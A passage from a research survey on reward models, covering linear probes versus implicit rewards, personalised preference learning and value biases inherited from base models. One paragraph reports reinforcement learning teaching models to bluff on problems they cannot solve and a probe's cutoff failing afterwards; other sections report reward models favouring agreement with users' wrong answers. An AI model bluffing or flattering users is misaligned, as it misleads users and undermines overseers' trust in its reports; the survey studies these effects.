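| Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The most accurate probe produced the weakest policy, as did the most accurate of the three reward models that Wang, Zeng and colleagues compared. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger models' probes gave many responses nearly the maximum score, so the policy had little difference in scores to learn from.

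### Other ways to read the same model

Asking a model for its judgement worked less well than using the probe on the science questions. Qwen3-1.7B reached a macro-F1 of 0.443 when it wrote a verdict and 0.449 when Xie and colleagues compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No", while the probe reached 0.835. Only the probe had been trained on GPT-4o's labels, so some of the gap reflects learning GPT-4o's standards. But even after the model was fine-tuned on GPT-4o's verdicts, its written verdicts scored only 0.708.

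The gap between asking a model for its preference and probing its features narrows as models grow. Galatolo and Beloucif found that Qwen3-0.6B was at chance when asked to choose between responses on Nectar, while a probe on the same model scored 75.3%. Qwen3-14B chose correctly 89.9% of the time with no probe. On HH-RLHF, however, even the largest model was surprisingly no better than chance when asked, which may partly reflect the prompt.

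A third method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to whole outputs. Direct preference optimization trains a policy π so that this implicit reward is higher for preferred outputs:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this implicit reward with an ordinary linear head, using the same base models, data and loss.

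Razin and colleagues' analysis of frozen features shows why a linear head and an implicit reward differ. After one training step on a pair, a linear head changes the score of a new output in proportion to φ_new · (φ_chosen − φ_rejected). A paraphrase of the chosen output has similar features, so its score rises too. An implicit reward depends on the exact tokens. Making one word more probable makes its alternatives, including synonyms, less probable, so a paraphrase's score can fall. For outputs one token long, they prove that with frozen features the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from the training data.

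They tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. Both kinds of reward model learned to prefer agreement with perfect accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the linear heads were right every time, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time. They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, this time adjusting all the weights.

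| Test data | Linear head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row shows that a linear head doesn't always predict preferences better than an implicit reward, and Razin and colleagues don't determine why. They do rule out one explanation for why the implicit reward does worse elsewhere, which is that it has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. On a puzzle about finding routes through a network, implicit rewards identified the correct answer in 99.3% of new pairs, although the same models could not generate a single correct answer.

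### When fine-tuning distorts good features

Fine-tuning can do harm when the pretrained features already suit a preference. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) shows that fine-tuning usually beats a linear probe on familiar data but can do worse when the test data are very different. Fine-tuning normally starts with an untrained head, so the early updates adjust the features to suit a bad head. Those updates change the features mainly along directions that the training data cover and leave the rest as they were, so the final head doesn't fit unfamiliar inputs. The paper proves that, with good enough pretrained features, a probe does better in the directions that the training data miss. It proposes training the head first and then fine-tuning everything, which improved accuracy on both kinds of data.

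Later results are mixed on whether fine-tuning improves judgments of text and images. Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on GPT-4o's verdicts before fitting a probe made the probe slightly worse on both of their datasets, though the same step slightly helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Galatolo and Beloucif compared a probe with a light form of fine-tuning, using 500 labels. The probe scored higher on HH-RLHF (57.7% vs. 56.5%) and UltraFeedback (62.1% vs. 57.2%) but lower on Nectar (75.3% vs. 85.5%). Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning added 11 points when the training data were 15,000 curated comparisons and nothing when they were altered captions.

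Frozen features are sometimes enough, depending on the comparisons as well as the model. The two text experiments mostly used test data similar to the training data, where fine-tuning should do better. They provide little evidence about the unfamiliar outputs a policy produces during optimisation, where the 2022 result would matter most.

### The argument that human values are already there

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth makes the much stronger claim that a system trained only to predict the world may come to represent human values in a simple way, and that later training could then use this representation.

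A model can predict people well without representing their values in a way that is easy to find. For example, a perfect simulation of every molecule in a person would predict everything the person does, but nobody could easily point to their values in it. Neural networks don't have the capacity for such detail, so they need summaries. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. "Tree" is an example, because the position of each molecule in a tree hardly affects anything at a distance. Networks trained on prediction often represent trees by a single neuron or direction, and Wentworth gives a 70% chance that they will represent human values simply too.

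The next step is to train on human feedback. Any feedback is only a proxy for what people value, but a learner that already has a simple model of human values can score well by using that model. Wentworth estimates a 10% to 20% chance that this step works if the first one has, and about a 10% chance that the whole path works. His long-term estimate for the whole path is half that.

A reviewer of the post points out that values that are simple to express in the inherited features take fewer labels to learn. The multitask bounds describe the same advantage, and the probe results offer some support for it. Correctness and pleasantness can be read easily with probes, but general human preferences only in part. Wentworth later clarified that he is confident only that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions. He is less sure about the values themselves,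 which vary more between cultures.

Another commenter separates two meanings of "human values". A language model will certainly learn how people use the phrase, but that usage is contradictory and full of displays of virtue. The phrase can also mean the values an ideal philosopher would reach after long reflection. The commenter doubts that these are a natural concept at all, and so considers even 10% much too high.

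### Errors in the labels

Making preferences easier to learn doesn't correct errors in the labels. The same reviewer notes that good features can reduce the amount of data needed, but not to zero, and that the learner still needs a correct account of how the data relate to what people value. If annotators reward confident mistakes, a model with good features will quickly learn to reward them too.

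Wentworth's proposal depends on the labels being good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how the annotators decide. He admits that labels may never meet both conditions. A simple example suggests how few comparisons it could take to reveal the annotators' decision rule. Suppose the features contain one direction for an answer's true quality and another for what annotators approve of. The two directions rank 10% of pairs differently, and on every pair the label has a 75% chance of matching approval. A head that measures approval will match 75% of the labels, and one that measures quality will match 70%. About ten of every 100 comparisons will be pairs that the two heads rank differently, and with ten such pairs, the approval head has a 92% chance of fitting the labels better. It would take more comparisons if approval lay in a low-variance direction and quality did not,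 but reward models usually train on thousands.

### Representing a value and scoring by it

A model can represent a value without being trained to act on it. A language model has to represent both cruelty and kindness to predict stories, and it will continue either kind of story. A reward model is different because training ties its score to some direction in the features, though that direction may be the wrong one.

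*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a probe that still ranked problems well after its original cutoff had stopped giving usable yes-or-no answers. The probe was fitted before reinforcement learning taught some models to bluff on problems whose answers they could not derive. After that training, it still gave higher scores to the derivable problems. In ten runs where honest behaviour collapsed, the probability that it ranked a random derivable problem above a random underivable one was between 0.92 and 0.99. But the scores had shifted, and on average the underivable problems now fell on the "derivable" side of the cutoff.

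To show that a model uses the information a probe reads from its features, researchers have to change those features. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem, then found the 1% of neurons in a layer that the probe relied on most. Setting those neurons to zero cut accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers, while doing the same to a random 1% left it at 74.6%. In a test on one layer, recall of facts hardly changed. The model therefore seems to need these neurons for reasoning. But Xu and colleagues caution that the neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. If so, the drop in accuracy would not show that the model was using a prediction of its own success.

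## Learning one new person's preferences from a few answers

Most of the probes above learned one preference for everyone. The multitask bounds also predict that a new person should need to give only a few answers once the shared features have been trained on other people's comparisons. Several research groups have tested this on people whose comparisons were not used to train the features.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A single reward model can satisfy at most 51% of them, while one that scores answers separately for each person can satisfy everyone. This also removes the preference cycles that come from pooling different people's choices.

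### More people or more answers from each

A reward model that suits the people who trained it may not suit the rest of the population. To bound the difference, Barreto and colleagues suppose that m raters, drawn at random, each label n pairs. For a fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its average loss on these labels and its expected loss over everyone is at most

(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm · (W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

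The loss is capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. W measures how much the loss varies from pair to pair for the same rater, and B measures how much the average loss varies between raters. Collecting more answers from each rater shrinks W/n but leaves B unchanged, so the bound levels off above zero. The whole expression shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m as raters are added.

The table gives the bound for δ = 0.05, with illustrative values of 0.04 for W and 0.01 for B.

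| Raters | Answers from each | Total labels | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.062 |
| 60 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.061 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.008 |

The floor is a real limit rather than an artefact of the proof, because asking the same 60 people more questions reveals more about those 60 but not how well they represent everyone else. Baxter's result requires many tasks for the same reason, whereas Park and colleagues avoid that requirement by assuming that people's weights cover every direction.

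When training selects the model, rather than the model being fixed in advance, g also includes the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models the learner could have chosen, so a more flexible model has a higher floor. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is smallest when every label comes from a different rater. Collecting only one label per rater would be a mistake, though, because the learner needs information about how one person's choices fit together to find the shared features, and a single answer provides almost none.

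Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, prove a related result for newcomers. In their method each person's taste is a blend of K prototype tastes, so a newcomer adds only K blending weights, which can't be negative and must sum to 1. If the shared map is linear, D is the length of the feature vector, N the number of people in training and m the number of answers from each person, the excess loss for a newcomer is at most of order

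√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

up to logarithms. More answers reduce only √(K/m), and more people reduce only the part that pays for the shared map and prototypes. With 1,024 features, that part stays above 1 until more than a million people have contributed, and the loss itself can't exceed 1. So the bound guarantees nothing at realistic sizes, although it agrees with Barreto and colleagues about which errors extra answers can't remove.

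### How accuracy grows with a newcomer's answers

Barreto and colleagues tested the idea with Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google. They replaced its last layer with 32 outputs that serve as the shared features, and gave each rater their own weight vector, as Park and colleagues did. Unlike Park and colleagues, they trained the whole language model along with the raters' weights, using labels marked with an anonymous rater number. The system then has to learn only 32 weights for each new rater.

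The users were simulated, which let the researchers control how much the users disagreed. A program measured 13 properties of each response, including its length, its alliteration, its share of vowels, adverbs and punctuation, and its number of synonyms for words in the prompt. Each user either liked or disliked each property, which allowed 8,192 different users, and always chose the response with the higher total score across the properties. In the main tests, users liked each property with probability 0.7. Sixty users each labeled about 3,200 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, and 500 others served as new users. The reward model was not given the 13 measurements.

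| Answers from the newcomer | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A generic reward model, trained without rater numbers, scored 62.6%. Personalising on five or fewer answers therefore made predictions worse than not personalising, and it begins to help between five and ten answers. Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the early loss by starting each newcomer at the average of the earlier users' weights.

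Ten answers aren't enough to identify one of these users completely. Thirteen independent likes and dislikes, each with probability 0.7, contain about 11.5 bits of information, and ten choices between two responses supply at most ten bits. Thirty answers could supply enough, and most of the improvement had come by then, though the result at 30 is the least certain, with a margin of eight points either way. The labels contain no noise, so a perfect model would score 100%. The curve nearly levels off at 79%, which suggests that the learned features only partly capture the 13 properties, although fitting the weights more thoroughly might also have helped.

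As the bound predicts, accuracy for newcomers rose as the number of training raters grew from 20 to 100. But the number of labels per rater stayed constant, so the total number of labels rose too. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether spreading a fixed number of labels across more raters would improve accuracy.

The adapted models also worked for choosing among responses. Barreto and colleagues generated 40 responses to each test prompt with two larger Gemma models, then had the generic model and a personalised model adapted with 30 answers each choose one. According to the users' true scores, the personalised model's choice won more often, and the gap widened as the number of candidates increased. This is encouraging because the candidates came from different language models than the training responses did.

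### Why generic features did not adapt

The study's most informative comparison keeps the adaptation step the same but changes the source of the features. Barreto and colleagues froze all but the last layer of the generic reward model, then fitted a new last layer to ten answers from each new person. Accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as the generic model's 62.6% and well below the 70.5% from features trained with raters identified by number. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing people can't capture how people differ.

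There is good reason to expect this, because the learner needs diverse tasks and pooling everyone's labels leaves it with only one. The average user in this population likes all 13 properties equally, so the sum of the 13 predicts the pooled labels about as well as any score can. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for keeping properties such as vowels and adverbs separate.

The control is confounded, however, because the researchers fitted 1,024 weights to ten answers for the generic model, one for each feature its last layer reads, but only 32 for the personalised model. The generic features may have contained the 13 properties, but with too little variance for ten answers to find them. Compressing the generic features to 32 directions, or allowing several hundred answers, could help show whether the properties were absent or just hard to detect. The study also did not fit newcomers'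 weights to Gemma's original features, so it compares two ways of training a reward model but does not show how much pretraining alone contributes to learning a person's preferences.

More flexible adaptation did even worse. In a version modelled on the method of Park and colleagues, a small network learned new features together with the newcomers' weights. With ten answers per person, it scored 55.4% with three hidden layers and 52.4% with five. With 100 answers per person, neither network scored above 57.1%.

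Barreto and colleagues also tried putting a newcomer's ten answers in the prompt of a language model. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o then predicted the newcomer's other choices with about chance accuracy. For a simpler user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini scored 62.0% with the examples and 63.4% without them, so it seems to have ignored them. These results are weak evidence against learning from context, because both models date from 2024, the prompt asked for an impartial and objective judgement of quality rather than a guess at one person's taste, and the test involved choosing text by its share of vowels, which hardly anyone does.

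A test with less artificial preferences used existing reward models in place of people. Eight reward models ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, and ten ranked pairs from the PersonalLLM dataset. The researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. They trained the features on all the reward models but one, then adapted to the one left out using 50 of its choices. The personalised model matched or beat the generic one in most cases. Each reward model averages over many people's preferences, so individual people may differ from one another more than these reward models do.

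### Choosing what to ask

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, independently developed almost the same model and focused on asking fewer questions. They put everyone's choices in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses, and look for a few shared features that reproduce the table when weighted differently for each person. Fitting the features and weights together can give a poor solution, so they start from a standard matrix decomposition of the table and penalise large personal weights. Leaving out either step made the results vary more between runs.

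For a newcomer, the method adds up what the answers so far have revealed about each direction of the features:

H = Σ σ′(w · Δ) ΔΔᵀ + βI.

Here w is the current estimate of the newcomer's weights, σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and β is the strength of the penalty. The next question is the pair with the largest ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ, so its two responses differ most in directions that the earlier answers revealed little about. Someone who has answered several questions about length might next see two responses of equal length, one casual and one formal. The method also generates responses to fit the question instead of searching through existing ones. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, and a separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers to match the shared approach.

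With 40 answers per person, accuracy improved little beyond about six shared features, fewer than the ten in the worked example for the bounds. The decomposition of the table showed a bend at a similar number. But language models simulating people supplied most of the labels, and the models' preferences may be simpler and more regular than those of real people.

### Evidence from real people

The table needs several people's judgements of each pair, but such data are scarce, and PRISM lacks them despite having about 1,500 participants. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models play the participants and add enough judgements to give each prompt 50. Responses chosen for a new participant beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from that participant and 80.2% after ten. When the system prompt instead contained instructions that participants had written about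 themselves, the responses won only 61.9% of the time. A few choices seemed to be a better guide to people's preferences than their own descriptions. However, a language model judged these comparisons, so the method may have learned the habits of simulated participants.

The same researchers also had 28 volunteers choose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The method learned each volunteer's preferences from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a version rewritten for them. Volunteers chose the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The features came entirely from simulated users, each with two of 14 traits such as a liking for concise or for elaborate answers, yet they carried over to real people well enough to be useful.

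The volunteers preferred the rewritten answers, but this experiment doesn't show that personalization was the reason. If most of them shared a preference, such as for shorter answers, rewriting everyone's answers in the same way might have worked nearly as well. Giving some volunteers answers tailored to somebody else would have tested this.

The experiments on human datasets in *PAL* are weaker evidence about individuals than they appear to be. One uses summaries of Reddit posts but replaces the human labels with a rule that the majority group always prefers the longer summary and the minority group the shorter one. With ten answers from each newcomer, the full version of the method was right 91.6% of the time, against 55.4% for a standard method that ignores who is answering. However, the method only has to learn which of two groups a newcomer belongs to, which is one bit of information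 that a single informative pair could supply. A version that trained a small network on frozen features reached only 74.7%, which suggests that even a preference about length can be hard to read from a small model's features without fine-tuning.

The other main test used real choices between computer-generated images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. A small network trained on frozen image features predicted the choices of people seen in training with 70.0% accuracy, against 68.0% for an older reward model with about 150 times as many trained parameters. Even with a single prototype for everybody, the small network beat the reward model, so personalisation didn't cause the gain. Chen and colleagues point out that strict labelling instructions make people's answers more alike, and that a few heavy users supplied much of the data.

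Shenfeld and colleagues tested PAL on their own simulated users. After ten answers, its responses beat unpersonalised ones 59% of the time, compared with 83% for their method. One possible cause is that PAL must represent each new person as a blend of its prototypes. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it can't represent someone whose taste lies outside that range, however many questions they answer. Researchers rarely tune a competing method as carefully as its inventors would, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

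### When other people's preferences teach the wrong features

In robot simulations, researchers know which features determine a simulated person's preferences, so they can check whether a network has learned them. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a robot arm carrying a cup across a table. The network received each movement as 2,037 numbers, but the simulated people cared about only four things: the cup's height above the table, whether it stayed upright, how close it came to a laptop, and how close it came to a person.

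The researchers pretrained networks in several ways, then gave each one up to 190 comparisons from a person with new weights on the four features. Networks pretrained on other people's comparisons often did worse than a randomly initialized network. All the methods based on comparisons worked better when the whole network could keep learning, and the researchers reported those versions, so frozen features don't explain the result.

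Omission and entanglement can both explain this. Training on the answers of someone who doesn't mind where the laptop is doesn't push the network to represent the laptop's position. If movements near the laptop also tend to be low, the network can use one as a stand-in for the other. It then predicts badly for a new person who wants the cup low but far from the laptop. A randomly initialised network has no such association to undo. Similarly, Askell and colleagues found that models with no earlier training did better than models first trained on a badly scrambled order.

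Adding more people should help, but when the total number of comparisons is fixed, each person supplies fewer. With 1,000 comparisons, ten simulated people supply 100 each, while 50 supply only 20 each. In a simpler grid world, pretraining on ten people gave better features than pretraining on one or on 50. The features from 50 people predicted the true features less well than random features did.

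Barreto and colleagues did learn useful features from other people's preferences, but they started from a pretrained language model and had 3,200 labels from each rater, while Bobu and colleagues had at most 1,000 in total. The two results are consistent if training on preferences can organise features a network already has, or build new ones when labels are plentiful, but can't build good ones from a few hundred answers.

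Bobu and colleagues proposed instead showing a person three movements and asking which two are most alike. The network learns to place those two close together and the third further away. An answer can depend on every feature the person notices, including those that don't matter for the current task. With 1,000 of these answers, the frozen features gave more accurate reward models than any of the other kinds of pretraining. With 100 answers on the robot arm, they were no better than random unless the network had first learned to reconstruct the movements.

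The researchers repeated the test with ten people and two features, height and distance from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity questions and then 100 comparisons based on an assigned scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen. The learned features predicted the true ones about twice as well as random features did, and they helped almost as much for a person whose similarity answers were left out of training. Reward accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount, but much less than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to decide which two movements were most alike when both features changed, so similarity judgements may also depend on how people weigh the features. The researchers had told everyone in advance which two features mattered.

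### Features learned without any preferences

A network can also learn features before it is trained on any human judgements, as language models do. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a shared encoder to predict how a robot's state would change at the next step, using recorded movements of four simulated walking and running robots. This task resembles predicting the next word. They then froze the encoder and trained heads on top of it with good-or-bad labels from 30 scripted users.

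Each head serves a group of users rather than one person. The method alternates between two steps:

1. It assigns each user to the head that best explains that user's labels.
2. It retrains every head, giving full weight to its own group's labels and a small weight to everyone else's, so that a head with few users doesn't overfit.

With only 50 or 100 labels from each user, policies for three or five groups satisfied users better than a single shared policy or 30 individual ones. This held for both the average user and the least satisfied 30%. Replacing the pretrained encoder with an ordinary network lowered average satisfaction across the four robots from 0.65 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

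Pooling labels within a group mattered more than knowing the right features. Kim and colleagues compared their method with an alternative that was given the three features behind the users' labels, but estimated each user's weights separately before grouping similar users. With five groups, their method scored 0.54 on a measure of group separation, and the alternative scored 0.27. Even with perfect features, fifty labels were too few to place each user accurately, but pooling labels within a group corrected individual errors.

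All 30 users took part in training, so the study doesn't test newcomers directly. Matching a newcomer to one of a few heads could take fewer answers than fitting a personal weight vector, but it would ignore any of their tastes that no group shares.

### Features that match human judgements of similarity

If people's similarity judgments are a good source of features, a pretrained model whose representations match those judgments more closely should learn their values faster and with fewer harmful mistakes. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions of actions. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on morality and nine other scales, and judged how similar the actions were.

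A simple learner then chose actions and received noisy versions of the ratings as rewards. Its only representation of the actions was a table of similarities from a language model, which it used to predict the rating of an untried action from the ratings of similar ones. If stealing candy earns a low rating and the table puts shoplifting close to it, the learner can avoid shoplifting without trying it. The learner practised on 25 actions for 1,000 steps, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

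They repeated this with tables from more than a dozen language models and measured how closely each table matched the human one. The numbers below are correlations between that match and the learner's results. A "bad" action is one rated below 50.

| Scale | Bad actions while learning | Average rating on new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | +0.14 | +0.63 |
| Integrity | +0.22 | +0.61 |
| Loyalty | +0.10 | +0.60 |
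| Social status | −0.19 | +0.55 |
| Compassion | +0.13 | +0.53 |
| Popularity | −0.20 | +0.45 |
| Honesty | −0.12 | +0.41 |
| Fairness | −0.18 | +0.35 |
| Enjoyability | −0.15 | +0.23 |
| Difficulty | −0.17 | −0.24 |

More human-like similarities were associated with better choices among new actions on nine of the ten scales. During learning, a closer match to people was associated with fewer bad actions on six scales, but with slightly more on morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Other differences between the language models could explain these mixed results. When Wynn and colleagues blended each model's similarity table with the human one, all the measures improved as the human share increased.

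The evidence on speed comes mainly from simulations in which a perfect similarity table was corrupted by varying amounts. The learner needed more steps as the corruption increased, and past a certain point it did worse than a learner that ignored similarity. In the experiments with human ratings, every learner had the same number of steps, so a higher average rating during practice is only indirect evidence of faster learning.

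The similarities have to suit the value as well as the person. When learning morality, the learner took 594 bad actions out of 1,000 with a table based only on the character count of each description, compared with 38 with the human table. But when the reward was the length of the description, the length table did better than the human one. Difficulty was the one scale on which human-like similarities didn't help with new actions. Wynn and colleagues suggest this is because what counts as difficult depends on each person's abilities, whereas their ratings and similarities were averages over many people. If so, this failure matters more for personalisation than the length example does.

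## What reward models carry over from their base models

People label only a tiny share of the outputs that a reward model will later score. The score of any other output depends on how close its features in the base model are to those of the labelled outputs. Suppose a developer trains reward models from two different base models on the same comparisons, none of which concern love or freedom. If one base model's features for "love" are closer to those of good answers than its features for "freedom" are, its reward model will score "love" higher. The other reward model may score "freedom" higher.

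Finished reward models usually differ in both their base models and the preference comparisons they were trained on, so a bias in a reward model is easier to detect than to trace to its source.

### Love and freedom

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of inheritance. It follows a 2025 study in which Christian and others used ten leading open reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but the one based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one based on Llama favored variants of "Freedom". Across all ten, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked tokens.

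To measure the difference in values, the 2026 study used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. "Agency" words concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and "communion" words concern relationships ("love", "friends"). The researchers tested six reward models based on Llama 3 and four based on Gemma 2, using 54 versions of the question. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computation, the researchers scored only the listed words this time.

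The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did when the question was about the best thing, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Greater familiarity with communion words would not explain this, because it would raise their rank for both questions. Differences on a second list, of moral terms, were less convincing. Gemma-based models ranked words for loyalty and sanctity higher for both questions, so those differences may have little to do with values.

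For both agency and communion words, the two groups' average ranks were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If the ranks followed bell curves, a random rank from the group that favoured a kind of word would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models favoured agency words only relative to the Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

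The same split exists in the base models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns as answers. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the versions trained only to predict text. The difference therefore predates both instruction tuning and the preference comparisons.

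They also looked for the tokens on which the two models differ most, without choosing a word list in advance. If p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's, the token's score is

½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The log ratio of Llama's and Gemma's probabilities for a token is the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, as in direct preference optimization. Each token's score is this log ratio multiplied by the average of the two probabilities, so tokens that neither model would use score close to zero. A token with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 40% in Llama scores 0.35. A token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion scores almost zero, although its log ratio is five times as large. Of about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings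 of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### The same comparisons on different base models

Existing reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and used the same settings and comparisons for both. The gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed early in training. It then levelled off without closing, even after two passes through all 77,000 comparisons.

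Subsets of another dataset, with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, gave similar results. The gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000, or about four years of full-time work for one person at five minutes per comparison. For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, 106,000 comparisons were not enough to close the gap with either of the others.

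Kaufmann and colleagues needed only about 580 comparisons to predict most held-out choices, but removing a reward model's inherited leaning toward freedom or love takes many more. This is probably because general preference data contain few pairs in which one answer appeals to freedom and the other to love. Thousands of comparisons of recipes and computer code may hardly affect the scores of either word.

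The figure of 100,000 is specific to an experiment with one question, one pair of values and two small models. The researchers trained only a small low-rank addition to each model's weights, and training all the weights might remove the leaning sooner. But a striking gap remained between two reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

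### What one-word answers can show

Scoring every possible single-token answer finds the highest-scoring one with certainty, whereas sampling longer responses could miss a strong preference. But reward models train on full responses, so a single token is unfamiliar input. After training, the Qwen-based model gave one of its highest scores to "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word common in software licences, and the Llama-based model gave its highest score to "groot".

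The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, up to nine or more, and found the same qualitative patterns. This is some evidence that the leaning extends beyond single words, but the questions were still of the same abstract kind. None of these tests measured how often the leaning would change which of two full responses a reward model prefers. If someone asks whether to take a job far from their family, a Llama-based reward model might favour advice about independence, or differences in the responses' relevance and clarity might matter far more.

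Christian and colleagues expect the leanings to reach the language models that developers train against these reward models, because training favours whatever scores highest, but they did not train a policy to check. A direct test would score pairs of full responses that are equally good but appeal to different values, using reward models trained on the same comparisons but built on different base models, and then train a policy against each reward model.

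### Text from the base model itself

For its audit, *RewardBench 2* collected full responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models with different bases rank them. The responses differed in quality, so a Qwen-based reward model could rank Qwen's responses first simply because they were better. The analysis therefore compared how different reward models ranked the same responses. Qwen-based reward models ranked Qwen's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same pattern held for Llama and Tulu.

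The reward models' slight leaning towards their base model's own text could have come partly from the comparisons used to train them. The Tulu preference data include responses written by a Tulu model, and reward models trained on those data favoured Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. The leaning remained when the researchers analysed the two groups separately, so both the base model and the preference data contribute to it.

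A reward model built on Qwen may favour Qwen's answers because their style is familiar, or because it has inherited the standards that shaped Qwen's writing during instruction tuning. If Qwen was trained to give careful, step-by-step answers, the reward model could favour such answers from any source. Rewriting Qwen's answers in another model's style, without changing their content, would help to distinguish these explanations.

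### Length, hedging and agreement

Many other biases have a less obvious source. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three of which make it possible to roughly separate the influence of the base model from that of the training data. Two come from Skywork-Reward-V2 and share their training data and method, but one started from Llama-3.1-8B and the other from Qwen3-8B. The third, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also started from Llama-3.1-8B but was trained on different preference comparisons.

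In the length test, the reward models had to score a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the correct solution at nearly three times the length. In the hedging test, the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In the agreement test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model got right without a suggestion.

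| Test | Skywork data, Llama base | Skywork data, Qwen base | Ai2 data, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the correct solution is wordy | 7.5 points | 13.9 points | 25.0 points |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 27.1 points | 23.1 points | 22.6 points |
| Agreement with the user's wrong answer | 30.8% | 23.7% | 58.3% |

Changing the base model shifted the wordiness and agreement results by about 7 points each, while changing the training data shifted them by 17.5 and 27.5 points. This suggests that the training data matters more than the base model for both. But there is only one reward model of each kind, and the two developers' methods differ in more than their data.

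The loss on wordy solutions is also the opposite of the usual bias toward long answers. An older reward model in the study, based on the small model DeBERTa, chose correctly 49.5% of the time with concise solutions and 83.7% with wordy ones. Fein and colleagues point out that developers now curate their data to remove that bias, and suggest that this can go too far. Some of the loss may also come from mistakes that the rewriting introduced.

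The source of hedging's effect is harder to identify because accuracy fell by a similar amount for all three models. The annotators behind both datasets may have preferred confident answers, or both base models may associate confidence with quality. Researchers could start by comparing the probabilities that the base models give to hedged and direct answers, as Christian and colleagues did for agency and communion. If the base models don't favor direct answers, the preference data are probably responsible.

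Fein and colleagues also looked at style in general. For 4,800 responses, they measured how much more probability each of ten language models assigned to the text than the other models did, and correlated this difference with the reward. In absolute value, the correlations averaged only about 0.1 for each reward model, but reached between 0.2 and 0.4 for individual language models. The averages for the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models were almost the same (0.11 and 0.09), and we can't tell from them whether the favoured styles depend on the base model or the data.

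### Format biases from a hundred pairs

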